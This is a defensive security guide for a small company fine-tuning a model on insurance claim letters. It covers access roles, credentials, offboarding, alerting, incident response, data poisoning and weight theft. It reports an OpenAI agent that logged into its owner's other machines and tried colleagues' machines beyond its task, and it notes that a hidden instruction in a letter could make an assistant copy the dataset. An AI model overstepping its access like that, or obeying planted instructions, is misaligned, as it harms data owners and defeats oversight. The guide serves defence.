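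Attackers can also get in through an ordinary cloud machine. *Exposing hidden threats across the AI development lifecycle in the cloud* (Kestenberg, 2025) traces how an attacker could move from a cloud machine with a known flaw to a model on Google's Vertex AI, or to the model's training data. Kestenberg writes for Microsoft, which sells a product for finding such connections, but Hawkins's tests support the general point that training machines often hold passwords for other systems. Larkfield should delete test machines when each test ends.

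### Step 6: Separate permissions and make them expire

Least privilege becomes practical once Larkfield writes down a few roles and stops granting permissions person by person.

| Role | May read | May write | How long access lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller | Letters in their own queue | Labels, in a holding area | Until the contract ends |
| Programmer | Code, invented letters, test scores | Their own folder, proposed code changes | While employed |
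| Programmer with approval | Real letters or one checkpoint, inside the cloud | Their own folder | One day |
| Training job | One version of the dataset, its own checkpoints | New checkpoints | While the job runs |
| Merging job | Raw files and new labels | New dataset versions | A few minutes a night |
| Administrator | Settings, but not files | Permissions, with a second person's approval | One hour |

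Administrators need the second approver because anyone who can change permissions can grant themselves the right to read everything.

Ines now has permanent write access to the fine-tuning set, although she uses it for only a few minutes a day. Anyone who steals her session gets that access too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's changes to its research environments include reducing permanent privileges and removing vulnerable shared services. OpenAI's earlier system of expiring grants used GPT-4 to suggest a narrow role when someone searched for a resource, and people still had to approve the choice. Suggesting a role addresses a common cause of excessive permissions, as busy engineers request the broadest role when finding the right one takes too long.

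**Short-lived credentials** give programs temporary access, as expiring grants do for people. When a training job starts, the cloud gives it a credential that lasts an hour and renews it while the job runs, so nobody has to paste a key into the code. The alternative, a permanent key kept in the key store and replaced every 90 days, is simpler for a supplier whose software can't use temporary credentials. A key stolen at a random moment in those 90 days would work for another 45 days on average, against 30 minutes for the hourly credential. GitGuardian's finding about old keys also suggests that companies tend to neglect replacement.

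Half an hour is still enough to copy the fine-tuning set, so Larkfield's storage should also reject any credential used from outside the company's network.

Garcia strongly recommends encrypting datasets with keys that the customer controls. If Larkfield does this, an account needs permission to use the key as well as to read the file, so one careless setting no longer exposes the data. An intruder who steals an account with both permissions can still read the files.

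Code needs access permissions too. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people familiar with the company, who said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many projects. According to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, OpenAI replied that its most sensitive work is in separate, restricted repositories and that the shared repository contains no weights. Futurism, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has also been limiting how many employees can see sensitive information, a practice it calls "information tenting".

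Dividing up the code makes it harder for colleagues to reuse each other's work or spot each other's mistakes. Larkfield has few programmers, so it should restrict only the code that merges the data, starts training jobs or handles weights.

### Step 7: Give contractors and suppliers their own narrow access

Every contractor should have a personal account, even if an agency supplies ten of them. If they share one account, Larkfield can't tell who changed a label and can't remove one person without locking out the rest. Each account should expire when the contract ends. If Larkfield prefers monthly renewal, it takes a manager half an hour a month, at two minutes for each of the 15 contractors.

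The Alliance recommends that contracts with outside companies cover the removal of access. Larkfield's contract with a labelling supplier could require the supplier to report any worker's departure within a day. The Alliance also recommends that contractors sign confidentiality and acceptable-use terms before they receive access. Signing won't prevent deliberate theft, but contractors who have signed can't claim that nobody explained the rules.

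When a supplier needs files, Larkfield can send them or give the supplier a key to fetch them. If Larkfield sends them, no outside company holds a key to its storage, although the supplier still has a copy of the data. If the supplier must fetch them, its key should open one folder, work only from the supplier's network addresses and expire. Many suppliers will ask for access to the whole store because that is quicker to set up.

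Companies should check for impostors when a new worker starts. Someone who has seen the identity documents should hold a video call with the worker on the day the account opens, and the company should send the laptop only to an address it has verified. A new programmer can spend the first month without write access to data or training code. This frustrates honest people, who are the great majority, and delays their first useful work.

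### Step 8: Keep assistants and automated jobs from inheriting a person's access

A coding assistant running on a developer's laptop can usually open whatever the developer can. OpenAI saw an example of this problem when it replayed earlier internal tasks to test a new monitoring system. An agent noticed that a resource had disappeared, began exploring, and logged in to its owner's other machines without a good reason. It also tried to log in to other employees' machines. The barrier between employees stopped it, but it could use all of its owner's access. OpenAI judged the incident low in severity.

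Larkfield has three ways to set up an assistant:

- It runs as Ines, with all her permissions. This needs no preparation, and a hidden instruction in a claim letter could make it copy the dataset.
- It has an account of its own with fewer permissions. The logs then separate its actions from hers, though someone has to maintain another set of roles.
- It works on an isolated machine with a copy of the code and some invented letters, and returns a proposed change for Ines to review. This is the safest choice, but the assistant can't investigate a fault that occurs only with real data.

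Larkfield should normally use the isolated machine, with a separate account for the occasional fault in real data. Asking Ines to approve every command would be a poor substitute, because at 200 commands a day and ten seconds each, she would spend over half an hour a day clicking and would soon stop reading the commands. She should approve only the few actions that delete files, send data out or start a training job.

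Assistants that search company documents need the same limits. In October 2026 US authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described by NDTV, he also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. These are allegations, and his lawyers did not respond to a request for comment. Such a tool should never show people documents they couldn't open themselves. Even with that limit, it makes careless permissions more dangerous, because people can easily find files they would not otherwise have come across.

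Each automated job needs its own account. Kestenberg notes that training pipelines often run with high permissions and can reach storage, computing and passwords. Kestenberg also notes that companies often put fine-tuned models straight into their live products. Larkfield's nightly job should save its model as a candidate and leave the release to a person.

The code that these jobs run also needs protection. OpenAI restricts who may create or start the automated pipelines that build its infrastructure, and it requires more than one person to approve changes to the code those pipelines deploy. Two of Larkfield's programmers could approve each change to the merging and training code in a few minutes.

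### Step 9: Remove access when people leave or change jobs

Disabling Tomas's account at the login service on Friday afternoon would have stopped him logging in again. It might not have ended the session already open on his laptop, and it would have had no effect on a storage key he had copied in March. Someone at Larkfield should work through this list within an hour of a contract ending:

1. Disable the account and end every open session.
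2. Cancel the person's keys, including those for suppliers' services.
3. Replace any shared password or key the person could read.
4. Stop notebooks, jobs and assistants that run under the person's name, and move any that the company still needs to accounts of their own.
5. Collect the laptop, security keys and storage drives.
6. Record who did each item and when.

The fourth item shows why companies leave accounts open. If the nightly job runs under Tomas's account, closing that account on Friday evening breaks the job, so a manager leaves it open until Monday. A job with its own account keeps running after his is closed.

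Larkfield could start the process by hand, when a manager remembers, or automatically on the contract's end date. Automatic removal suits contractors, whose end dates are known. If nobody updates the date when a contract is renewed, the contractor will be locked out, which is embarrassing but easy to fix. Staff who resign or are dismissed have no end date set in advance, so the person who handles payroll has to send the notice.

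The Alliance also covers changes of role. A labeller who becomes a programmer should lose the labelling role on the same day, because an account that can both write labels and approve the merging code can get around the separation between the two roles.

### What each control does about each risk

The ratings are judgements, and they assume that Larkfield has set up each control properly.

| Control | Data poisoning | Model theft | Sensitive data disclosure |
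|---|---|---|---|
| Managed laptop | Lowers the chance of a stolen session | Same | Same, and finds or blocks stray local files |
| Remote desktop without file transfer | Almost none | Strong against downloads through the laptop | Strong against bulk copying, weak against photographs |
| Phishing-resistant key | Strong against fake login pages | Same | Same |
| Device-bound session | Strong against copied tokens, none against an intruder on the laptop | Same | Same |
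| Private addresses for notebooks and storage | Strong against outsiders | Same | Same |
| No standing write access to data | Strong | None | None |
| Expiring read access to weights and claim files | None | Strong | Strong, except for files already copied |
| Short-lived job credentials | Strong against old leaked keys | Same | Same |
| Separate accounts for assistants | Limits what a hidden instruction can change | Limits what it can copy | Same |
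| Prompt removal of access | Strong against leavers, none against current staff | Same | Same |

A company that chooses only the controls rated "strong" under model theft could leave every engineer able to rewrite the training data. None of the controls stops a labeller from using permitted access to enter bad labels, so a second person has to check the work. Larkfield also needs a dataset manifest to catch changes made in storage. Egress control has to work against an intruder who is already inside with a valid account.

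### Larkfield's first week, month and quarter

Suppose 12 of the 25 staff write code. Including the five contract programmers, the controls will affect the daily work of 17 people. The estimates below assume one engineer does the set-up.

| When | What Larkfield does | Set-up time |
|---|---|---|
| First week | Match accounts to people and close the rest | Half a day |
| | Search the code history for keys and replace them all | 2 days |
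| | Look for open services from outside and block public addresses | Half a day |
| | Require a code on the labellers' portal and switch off device code login | Half a day |
| First month | Issue two security keys to each of the 40 people | 3 days |
| | Put end dates on contractor and supplier accounts | 1 day |
| | Give every job its own account and short-lived credentials | 4 days |
| | Close storage to outside connections and introduce the notebook template | 3 days |
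| First quarter | Put 30 laptops under company management | 7 days |
| | Introduce the roles and expiring access | 10 days |
| | Bind sessions to devices where services support it | 3 days |
| | Set up isolated machines for coding assistants | 5 days |

Setting up all the controls takes about 40 working days, or two months of one engineer's time. The first week's work takes three and a half days and hardly changes anyone's routine, so there is little reason to postpone it.

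After setup, the controls continue to take up the programmers' time. Suppose each programmer requests temporary access twice a week, at five minutes a request, and approves two requests from colleagues, at three minutes each. Add two notebook restarts a week at five minutes each and ten assistant approvals a day at ten seconds each. This takes about 34 minutes a week per person, or 1.4% of a 40-hour week, and nearly ten hours a week for 17 people.

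The number of access requests matters most. At ten a week instead of two, the time spent rises to about 98 minutes a person, or 28 hours for the group, and people will start looking for ways around the system. Larkfield should count the requests for the first month. If Ines needs approval for the same dataset every day, her role is too narrow and should include permission to read it.

The public evidence on the effort involved comes from OpenAI, which has much harder security problems than Larkfield. In August 2026 it wrote that meeting higher security standards for its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. Much of that work was to contain models that can attack other systems, which Larkfield's can't. NDTV cites one person as saying that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work that month. Will DePue,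 a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Larkfield's two months of engineering work is small by comparison, but it has far fewer engineers, and its customers will be asking for new features in the meantime.

Attackers are most likely to get into Larkfield through compromised laptops, but the plan leaves the laptop work to the last stage because it takes longer than any task in the first two. Larkfield can reduce that exposure by bringing the laptops under management in order of their users' access. The laptops used by Ines and anyone who can change permissions should come first, during the first month, which takes perhaps a day. The salespeople's laptops can wait until the end of the quarter, provided that none of the salespeople can open the claim files.

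## Testing the controls, detecting misuse and responding

After 40 days of set-up work, Larkfield still has to test whether its controls work. An engineer may have applied a setting to the wrong cloud account, or made an exception and forgotten it.

### Evidence an assessor should ask for

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) list what an assessor should check under each control. For remote access, the most useful checks are that logs record who opens datasets and weights, that the company keeps versions of its datasets, and that it signs checkpoints and validates them before release. Under the guidelines, assessors should also confirm that an outside audit covered the training environment. A company can hold a valid security certificate that covers its customer service but not its notebooks and clusters.

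The assessor is also instructed to get a complete list of models before taking a sample, by comparing an inventory with the logs of training jobs. If Larkfield lists 12 models and the logs contain 19, the assessor should start with the seven missing from the list.

Most of the checks begin with "verify" but don't specify a method, so an assessor could accept a written policy as proof of "strict access controls". Better evidence is something that only a company with the control could produce.

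| Larkfield's claim | Evidence to ask for | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only current workers have accounts | Today's account list, matched to the payroll | A policy on leavers |
| The logs record every read of the weights | The entry for a file that the assessor watched someone open ten minutes ago | A screenshot of the settings |
| Nobody can change the data unseen | Two versions of the dataset, and a record of who made each change between them | A statement that the store keeps versions |
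| Jobs reject unsigned checkpoints | A job that stops when someone gives it one | A folder of signatures |
| Alerts reach a person | The last ten alerts, with who closed each one and why | A list of alert rules |
| The company fixed last year's faults | Results of a second test of each fault | A plan with target dates |

### Seven tests Larkfield can run on itself

A director should approve the tests in writing, naming the accounts and hours, and someone should check the cloud provider's rules on testing. The dummy checkpoint is a file of random numbers stored with the real checkpoints, under the same permissions. The dummy dataset holds invented letters, in a folder that no real training job reads.

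| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| A programmer's account without approval tries to download the dummy checkpoint | The store refuses |
| A labeller's account tries to change the dummy dataset directly | The store refuses |
| An administrator changes one dummy record after the manifest is signed | A test training job stops before it loads the data |
| A notebook sends a megabyte of random data to an outside server that Larkfield owns but has not approved | The connection fails |
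| An ordinary account tries to copy the dummy checkpoint to a second cloud account, which Larkfield owns but has not approved | The cloud refuses |
| A tester keeps using a session after an administrator revokes it | Every service refuses within the time limit that Larkfield has set |
| A tester uses a decoy key | The person on call phones within 15 minutes |

A control passes only if the system gives the expected result, the log records the attempt under the right account, and the person on call notices without a reminder. A control that blocks an attempt silently gets only partial credit, because a real intruder would go on to try something else.

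A test action may fail for reasons other than the control, such as a mistyped file name or an outside server that is down. After each refusal, the tester should repeat the action with an account or address that should be allowed. If that fails too, the test hasn't shown that the control works.

Hawkins sensibly advises using a separate environment for tests that tamper with models, though its settings may differ from those in production. Larkfield can build that environment from the same configuration code and run only the harmless tests, such as the refused download, in production.

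Session revocation needs a separate test on each service, because access to some services can continue after the session is revoked. According to Microsoft's guide to revoking access, someone who signs in to a browser application through Entra ID, the company's login service, receives one session token from Entra and another from the application. Entra can't directly end the application's token, and the application may not send the user back to Entra while that token is valid. Other programs use access tokens, which last an hour by default and generally work until they expire.

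The test therefore produces a list of times. The code repository might refuse access at once, the notebook service after 50 minutes and the labelling portal after 11 hours. Larkfield could set a limit of one hour for any service that holds weights or claim files. If a service exceeds it, the emergency instructions have to include ending its sessions by hand.

Somebody answered the alarm in all four quarterly drills. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the team responds reliably, since a team that misses half its alarms would still pass all four about 6% of the time. Drills take little effort, so Larkfield could run one a month and vary the times, because a drill on a Tuesday morning doesn't test whether anyone would respond on a Saturday.

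### Which logs to keep

Larkfield needs records of logins, permission changes, reads and writes in storage, key store requests, model exports, training jobs and outgoing traffic. Cloud services often don't record individual file reads unless the customer switches that on, and without those records Larkfield could not tell which claim files an intruder opened. The Alliance wants logs to include successful actions as well as failed ones, since an intruder using a stolen session may cause no failures.

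The logs should go to a separate cloud account where programmers can't edit or delete them. The Alliance recommends storage that reveals tampering, a record of everyone who reads the logs, and an alert when the monitoring itself fails. Without that alert, staff could mistake a broken log collector for a lack of activity.

Differences between services' clocks can also make events appear in the wrong order. If the storage service's clock is five minutes behind the login service's, a theft can appear to start before the login that made it possible.

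Larkfield should keep its logs for two years, since Google needed records 19 months old to find Linwei Ding's first uploads. At a million entries a day and 500 bytes an entry, a year's logs take up about 180 gigabytes, less than a fifth of the size of one checkpoint. Logs can contain names and passwords, so Larkfield has to remove those before storing the logs.

### Signals for each risk

| Risk | Signals worth an alert |
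|---|---|
| Data poisoning | A write by any account except the merging job; a manifest that doesn't match; a labeller who suddenly disagrees with colleagues; a firm's name that becomes more common in the replies |
| Model theft | One account reading every part of a checkpoint; an export nobody requested; a change to who may use a snapshot; an unusual volume of outgoing traffic |
| Sensitive data disclosure | One account opening far more claim files than usual; a new public link; an account listing every storage area; unusual requests to the key store |

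For claim files, the alert should count records, because 2,000 of them are tiny next to a checkpoint. For weights, it should count bytes.

Hawkins also published a search for Azure Machine Learning that uses the order of events. It looks for an account that downloads model files and then replaces them. At Larkfield, neither the merging job nor the registry does both, so the search should produce few false alarms there.

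### Decoy files and keys

A decoy is a file or key that has no legitimate use, so any use of it is suspicious. Larkfield could put a decoy checkpoint in the store under an attractive name and leave a decoy key in an old notebook. The key should belong to an account with no permissions, and every attempt to use it should trigger an alarm. Attackers sometimes try a leaked key within minutes of finding it, so the alarm could come early.

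Decoys produce some false alarms. A backup job may copy the decoy file, a coding assistant may open every file in a folder, and Larkfield's own key scanner will find the key. The bigger weakness is that an intruder who copies only the files Ines normally uses will never touch a decoy. Larkfield must also keep the decoy out of folders that training jobs read, or it will end up in the training data.

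### Why most alerts will be false

Larkfield has 40 remote users who work about 250 days a year, which makes 10,000 user-days. Suppose an alarm goes off by mistake on 1% of them. That is 100 false alerts a year. If Larkfield has one real intrusion a year, lasting one day, and the alarm has an 80% chance of catching it, the probability that a given alert is real is

(0.8 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.8%.

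The person on call will open about 125 alerts for each real one. This is the base-rate problem, in which a fairly accurate test for a rare event gives mostly false alarms.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) shows how false alarms can outnumber real ones when intrusions are rare. Its example is a site with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two attempted intrusions a day. If the detector produced 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would still care when one went off. For two thirds of the alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag only one record in 100,000. Axelsson assumed these inputs rather than measuring them, but the arithmetic holds for any rare event.

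An error rate also means little without its unit. At Larkfield, a 1% error rate per user-day produces two false alerts a week, while the same rate per log record would produce 10,000 a day.

Combining signals helps detect misuse. Suppose a login from a new address (signal A) happens innocently on 1% of user-days, and an unusually large read (signal B) on 2%. Each has an 80% chance of appearing in a real intrusion, independently of the other.

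| Alert rule | False alerts a year | Chance of catching the intrusion | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 100 | 80% | 0.8% |
| B alone | 200 | 80% | 0.4% |
| Either A or B | 298 | 96% | 0.3% |
| Both on the same day, if unrelated | 2 | 64% | 24% |
| Both on the same day, if A and B often coincide innocently | 10 | 64% | 6% |
| Use of a decoy | 1 | 30% | 23% |

The fifth row is a more realistic version of the fourth. When Ines gets a new laptop, she may log in from her mother's house and download all her files again. The row assumes that a large read also occurs on a tenth of the days with a harmless login from a new address. The 30% figure for decoys is a guess.

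Requiring both signals cuts false alerts from 100 to ten or fewer, but misses about one intrusion in three. Larkfield can use both rules. Decoys and combined signals, which produce about 11 alerts a year, should ring someone's phone at any hour. Single signals can go on a list that an engineer reads weekly, which takes an hour at six alerts a week and ten minutes each.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma. Acting on every signal is expensive when intruders are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless. For a company of 40, the easiest way to check a signal is to phone the employee and ask, "Was that you logging in from Lisbon?" The call takes two minutes, and a false alarm causes only a little embarrassment.

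### The order of response

Whether a new password ends a stolen session depends on the product. According to Ping Identity's *Session invalidation*, its PingAM login software has no automatic way to end a user's sessions when the password changes. In Okta's *Revoke all user sessions*, an administrator can choose to end them during the reset. Auth0's *Revoke Refresh Tokens when a User Changes or Reset Password* explains that a reset ends the sessions but leaves refresh tokens valid. These are longer-lasting credentials that a program exchanges for new access tokens.

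Larkfield should therefore work in this order:

1. **Disable the account and revoke its sessions and refresh tokens.** Disabling comes first because an intruder who also knows the password could otherwise log straight back in. Then end the sessions in each application that keeps its own.
2. **Freeze writes.** Make the dataset store, checkpoint store and registry read-only, and pause the nightly job. The labellers lose some working time.
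3. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy the logs to an account that the intruder never had access to. Take a snapshot of the notebook machine before its automatic shutdown clears the memory. Disconnect the laptop, but do not wipe it yet, because Microsoft warns that nobody can recover the data afterwards.
4. **Replace every key the account could read.** LastPass replaced its keys while the intruder could still read the place where it stored them, so this step has to follow the first.
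5. **Reset the password from a clean device** and register new security keys if the intruder could have added one.

A company sometimes has reason to watch an intruder for a while before closing the account, to learn what else the intruder controls. Larkfield shouldn't do this, because it has nobody to watch continuously and the intruder could copy the whole fine-tuning set in seconds.

The steps after the fifth depend on what the intruder did. The Alliance advises companies to keep a chronological record of the discovery, containment and repairs. One person should do nothing else, because people who are fixing things forget when they did each thing.

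### One incident, with 12-hour and one-hour sessions

Suppose that, in the second week of Larkfield's plan, an infostealer copies Ines's session token. She can still write to the fine-tuning set, and storage still accepts outside connections. Larkfield signs a new version of the dataset every night. Its only telephone alert is triggered when a new address reads more than 5 gigabytes in an hour. The intruder uses a rented server with a 1-gigabit-per-second connection.

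| Tuesday | 12-hour session | One-hour session |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Ines signs in | Ines signs in |
| 10:40 | Still signed in | Signs in again after a break |
| 11:00 | Infostealer copies a token with ten hours left | Infostealer copies a token with 40 minutes left |
| 11:20 | Intruder lists every storage area | Same |
| 11:30 | Intruder has copied 2,000 claim files | Same |
| 11:35 | Intruder has rewritten 90 replies | Same |
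| 11:40 | Token still works | Token expires, and storage refuses the next request |
| 11:50 | Intruder starts copying a checkpoint | Locked out |
| 11:51 | Alert goes to Sam, the engineer on call, who is at lunch | No alert |
| 12:45 | Sam reads the alert and phones Ines, who says the login was not hers | Nobody knows |
| 12:55 | Sam disables her account and revokes her sessions at the login service | Nobody knows |
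| 13:10 | Sam ends the storage service's own session, and the copying stops | Nobody knows |
| 13:15 | Sam freezes writes and pauses the nightly job | Nobody knows |
| 02:00, Wednesday | Nightly job stays paused | Nightly job finds a manifest mismatch and stops |
| 08:30, Wednesday | Second day of the investigation | Sam sees the failed job and starts the response |

The shorter session protected only the checkpoint. The intruder needed just 15 of the 40 minutes that were left for the claim files and the 90 replies. The shorter session also made the intrusion harder to notice, because the only activity large enough to raise the alarm never happened. An alert that counted records would have reached Sam at 11:30 with either session length.

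If the intruder had started with the checkpoint and copied it between cloud accounts, the one-hour session would not have protected it either. If the infostealer had stayed on the laptop, it could also have copied a new token each time Ines signed in.

With the 12-hour session, the attacker copied about 600 gigabytes in 80 minutes. If Sam had read the alert immediately and still needed 25 minutes, the loss would have been about 195 gigabytes, roughly two thirds less. Larkfield can shorten the lunch gap by having a second person on call.

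Microsoft's access tokens could also be set to expire sooner, since Microsoft Q&A's *Revoking Azure AAD refresh token* gives a permitted lifetime of ten minutes to a day. But a program that holds a refresh token can renew its access tokens without user interaction, and so can a thief who has copied the refresh token.

### If the intruder changed the data

Larkfield compares the hashes of Monday night's signed version with those of the current file. The differences include the 90 altered replies and that morning's legitimate work, which Larkfield separates by account and address using the storage log.

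Monday's version is the last clean one only if the intruder first got in on Tuesday. Larkfield should pick the last version from before the earliest suspicious login, which may be weeks before the first change anyone has found. Ines's laptop might have had the infostealer since Thursday, in which case Sam has to check the versions from Friday and Monday too.

No model has been trained on the 90 replies, so Larkfield can repair the data by restoring the clean version and adding the labellers' work again. If a model had been trained on them, Larkfield would have three choices. It could go back to an earlier model trained without the altered data, which is the right emergency measure if that model still exists. It could also train the poisoned model further against the planted behaviour, or retrain from the licensed model on clean data.

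Repair is cheaper than retraining only if *R* + *pH* < *T*, where *R* is the cost of the repair, *p* the chance that something harmful survives it, *H* the cost of the resulting harm and *T* the cost of retraining. Suppose a repair costs Larkfield $3,000, a new fine-tuning run costs $20,000, and there is a one-in-four chance that something harmful survives the repair. Repair is then cheaper only if the harm would cost less than $68,000. A few fraudulent settlements could exceed that, so Larkfield should retrain.

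For a developer whose training run cost $50 million, the same formula often favours repairing the model or returning to a checkpoint saved before the poisoned data entered the run. But if the trigger is unknown, nobody can test whether the repair worked, so any value for *p* is a guess.

### If the intruder copied the weights

Larkfield estimates what data left by comparing the total the account read from the checkpoint store with the outbound traffic. According to the storage log, the rented server fetched about 60% of the checkpoint's parts. A model with 40% of its weights missing won't run, but Larkfield should be careful about calling the theft a failure, because someone with the original licensed model might be able to fill the gaps.

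If the log of reads is missing, Larkfield can calculate an upper limit on how much data was taken. A connection of 1 gigabit a second carries at most 450 gigabytes in an hour, which is less than the full model but more than the compressed 250-gigabyte version. After an hour of unexplained traffic, Larkfield should therefore assume that the thief has a working copy. The estimate also has to cover other accounts that the same server used.

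Larkfield then notifies the developer that licensed the original model to it. The Alliance recommends promptly notifying customers and regulators after a model theft, with evidence of how far the intruder got.

### If the intruder copied personal data

Larkfield can list the claimants from the 2,000 file names in the storage log. That list may miss other people mentioned in the letters, such as a claimant's spouse, doctor or neighbour.

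The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. UK law sets the same limit. An organisation can report in stages if it doesn't yet have all the facts, but must explain any delay beyond 72 hours. If the risk to people is high, which is likely with medical details, the organisation must also tell those affected directly without undue delay.

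When Larkfield became aware is debatable. Sam learned at 12:45 on Tuesday that the login was false, but may not have found the claim files in the log until the afternoon. Counting from 12:45 is safer and makes the deadline 12:45 on Friday. With the one-hour session, Larkfield would become aware on Wednesday morning and the deadline would fall on Saturday, so somebody has to be able to file a report at a weekend.

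If Larkfield holds the files on the insurers' behalf, it has to inform them without undue delay, and they report to the regulator. If Larkfield decided for itself to train on the letters, it may have to report as well. Before an incident, a lawyer should establish which applies and check the contracts for shorter deadlines.

### Damage that a response cannot undo

Even if Larkfield finishes every step above by Friday, it can't get back the claim files or a copied checkpoint. It can only make them less useful to an attacker. It can warn claimants about callers who know their medical history, and require a person to approve large settlements in case a fraudster is testing letters on a stolen copy of the model. Replacing the live model might help, but a letter that works on the old model may also work on a similar new one.

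Larkfield may first hear about poisoning from a customer. Suppose a released model had been trained on the 90 replies, and an insurer complained three months later about the repair firm. Larkfield would need to know which dataset version each model was trained on, so its training jobs should record that. At 500 letters a day, the model would have written about 45,000 replies by then. Larkfield could quickly search for the ones that name the firm if it had kept the replies, but keeping them creates another store of personal data to protect.

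If the backdoor's trigger is unknown, Larkfield has no firm's name to search for. It could withdraw the model, retrain on the last version it trusts and ask the insurers to review unusually large settlements from those three months, but it could not tell them that these included every affected settlement.
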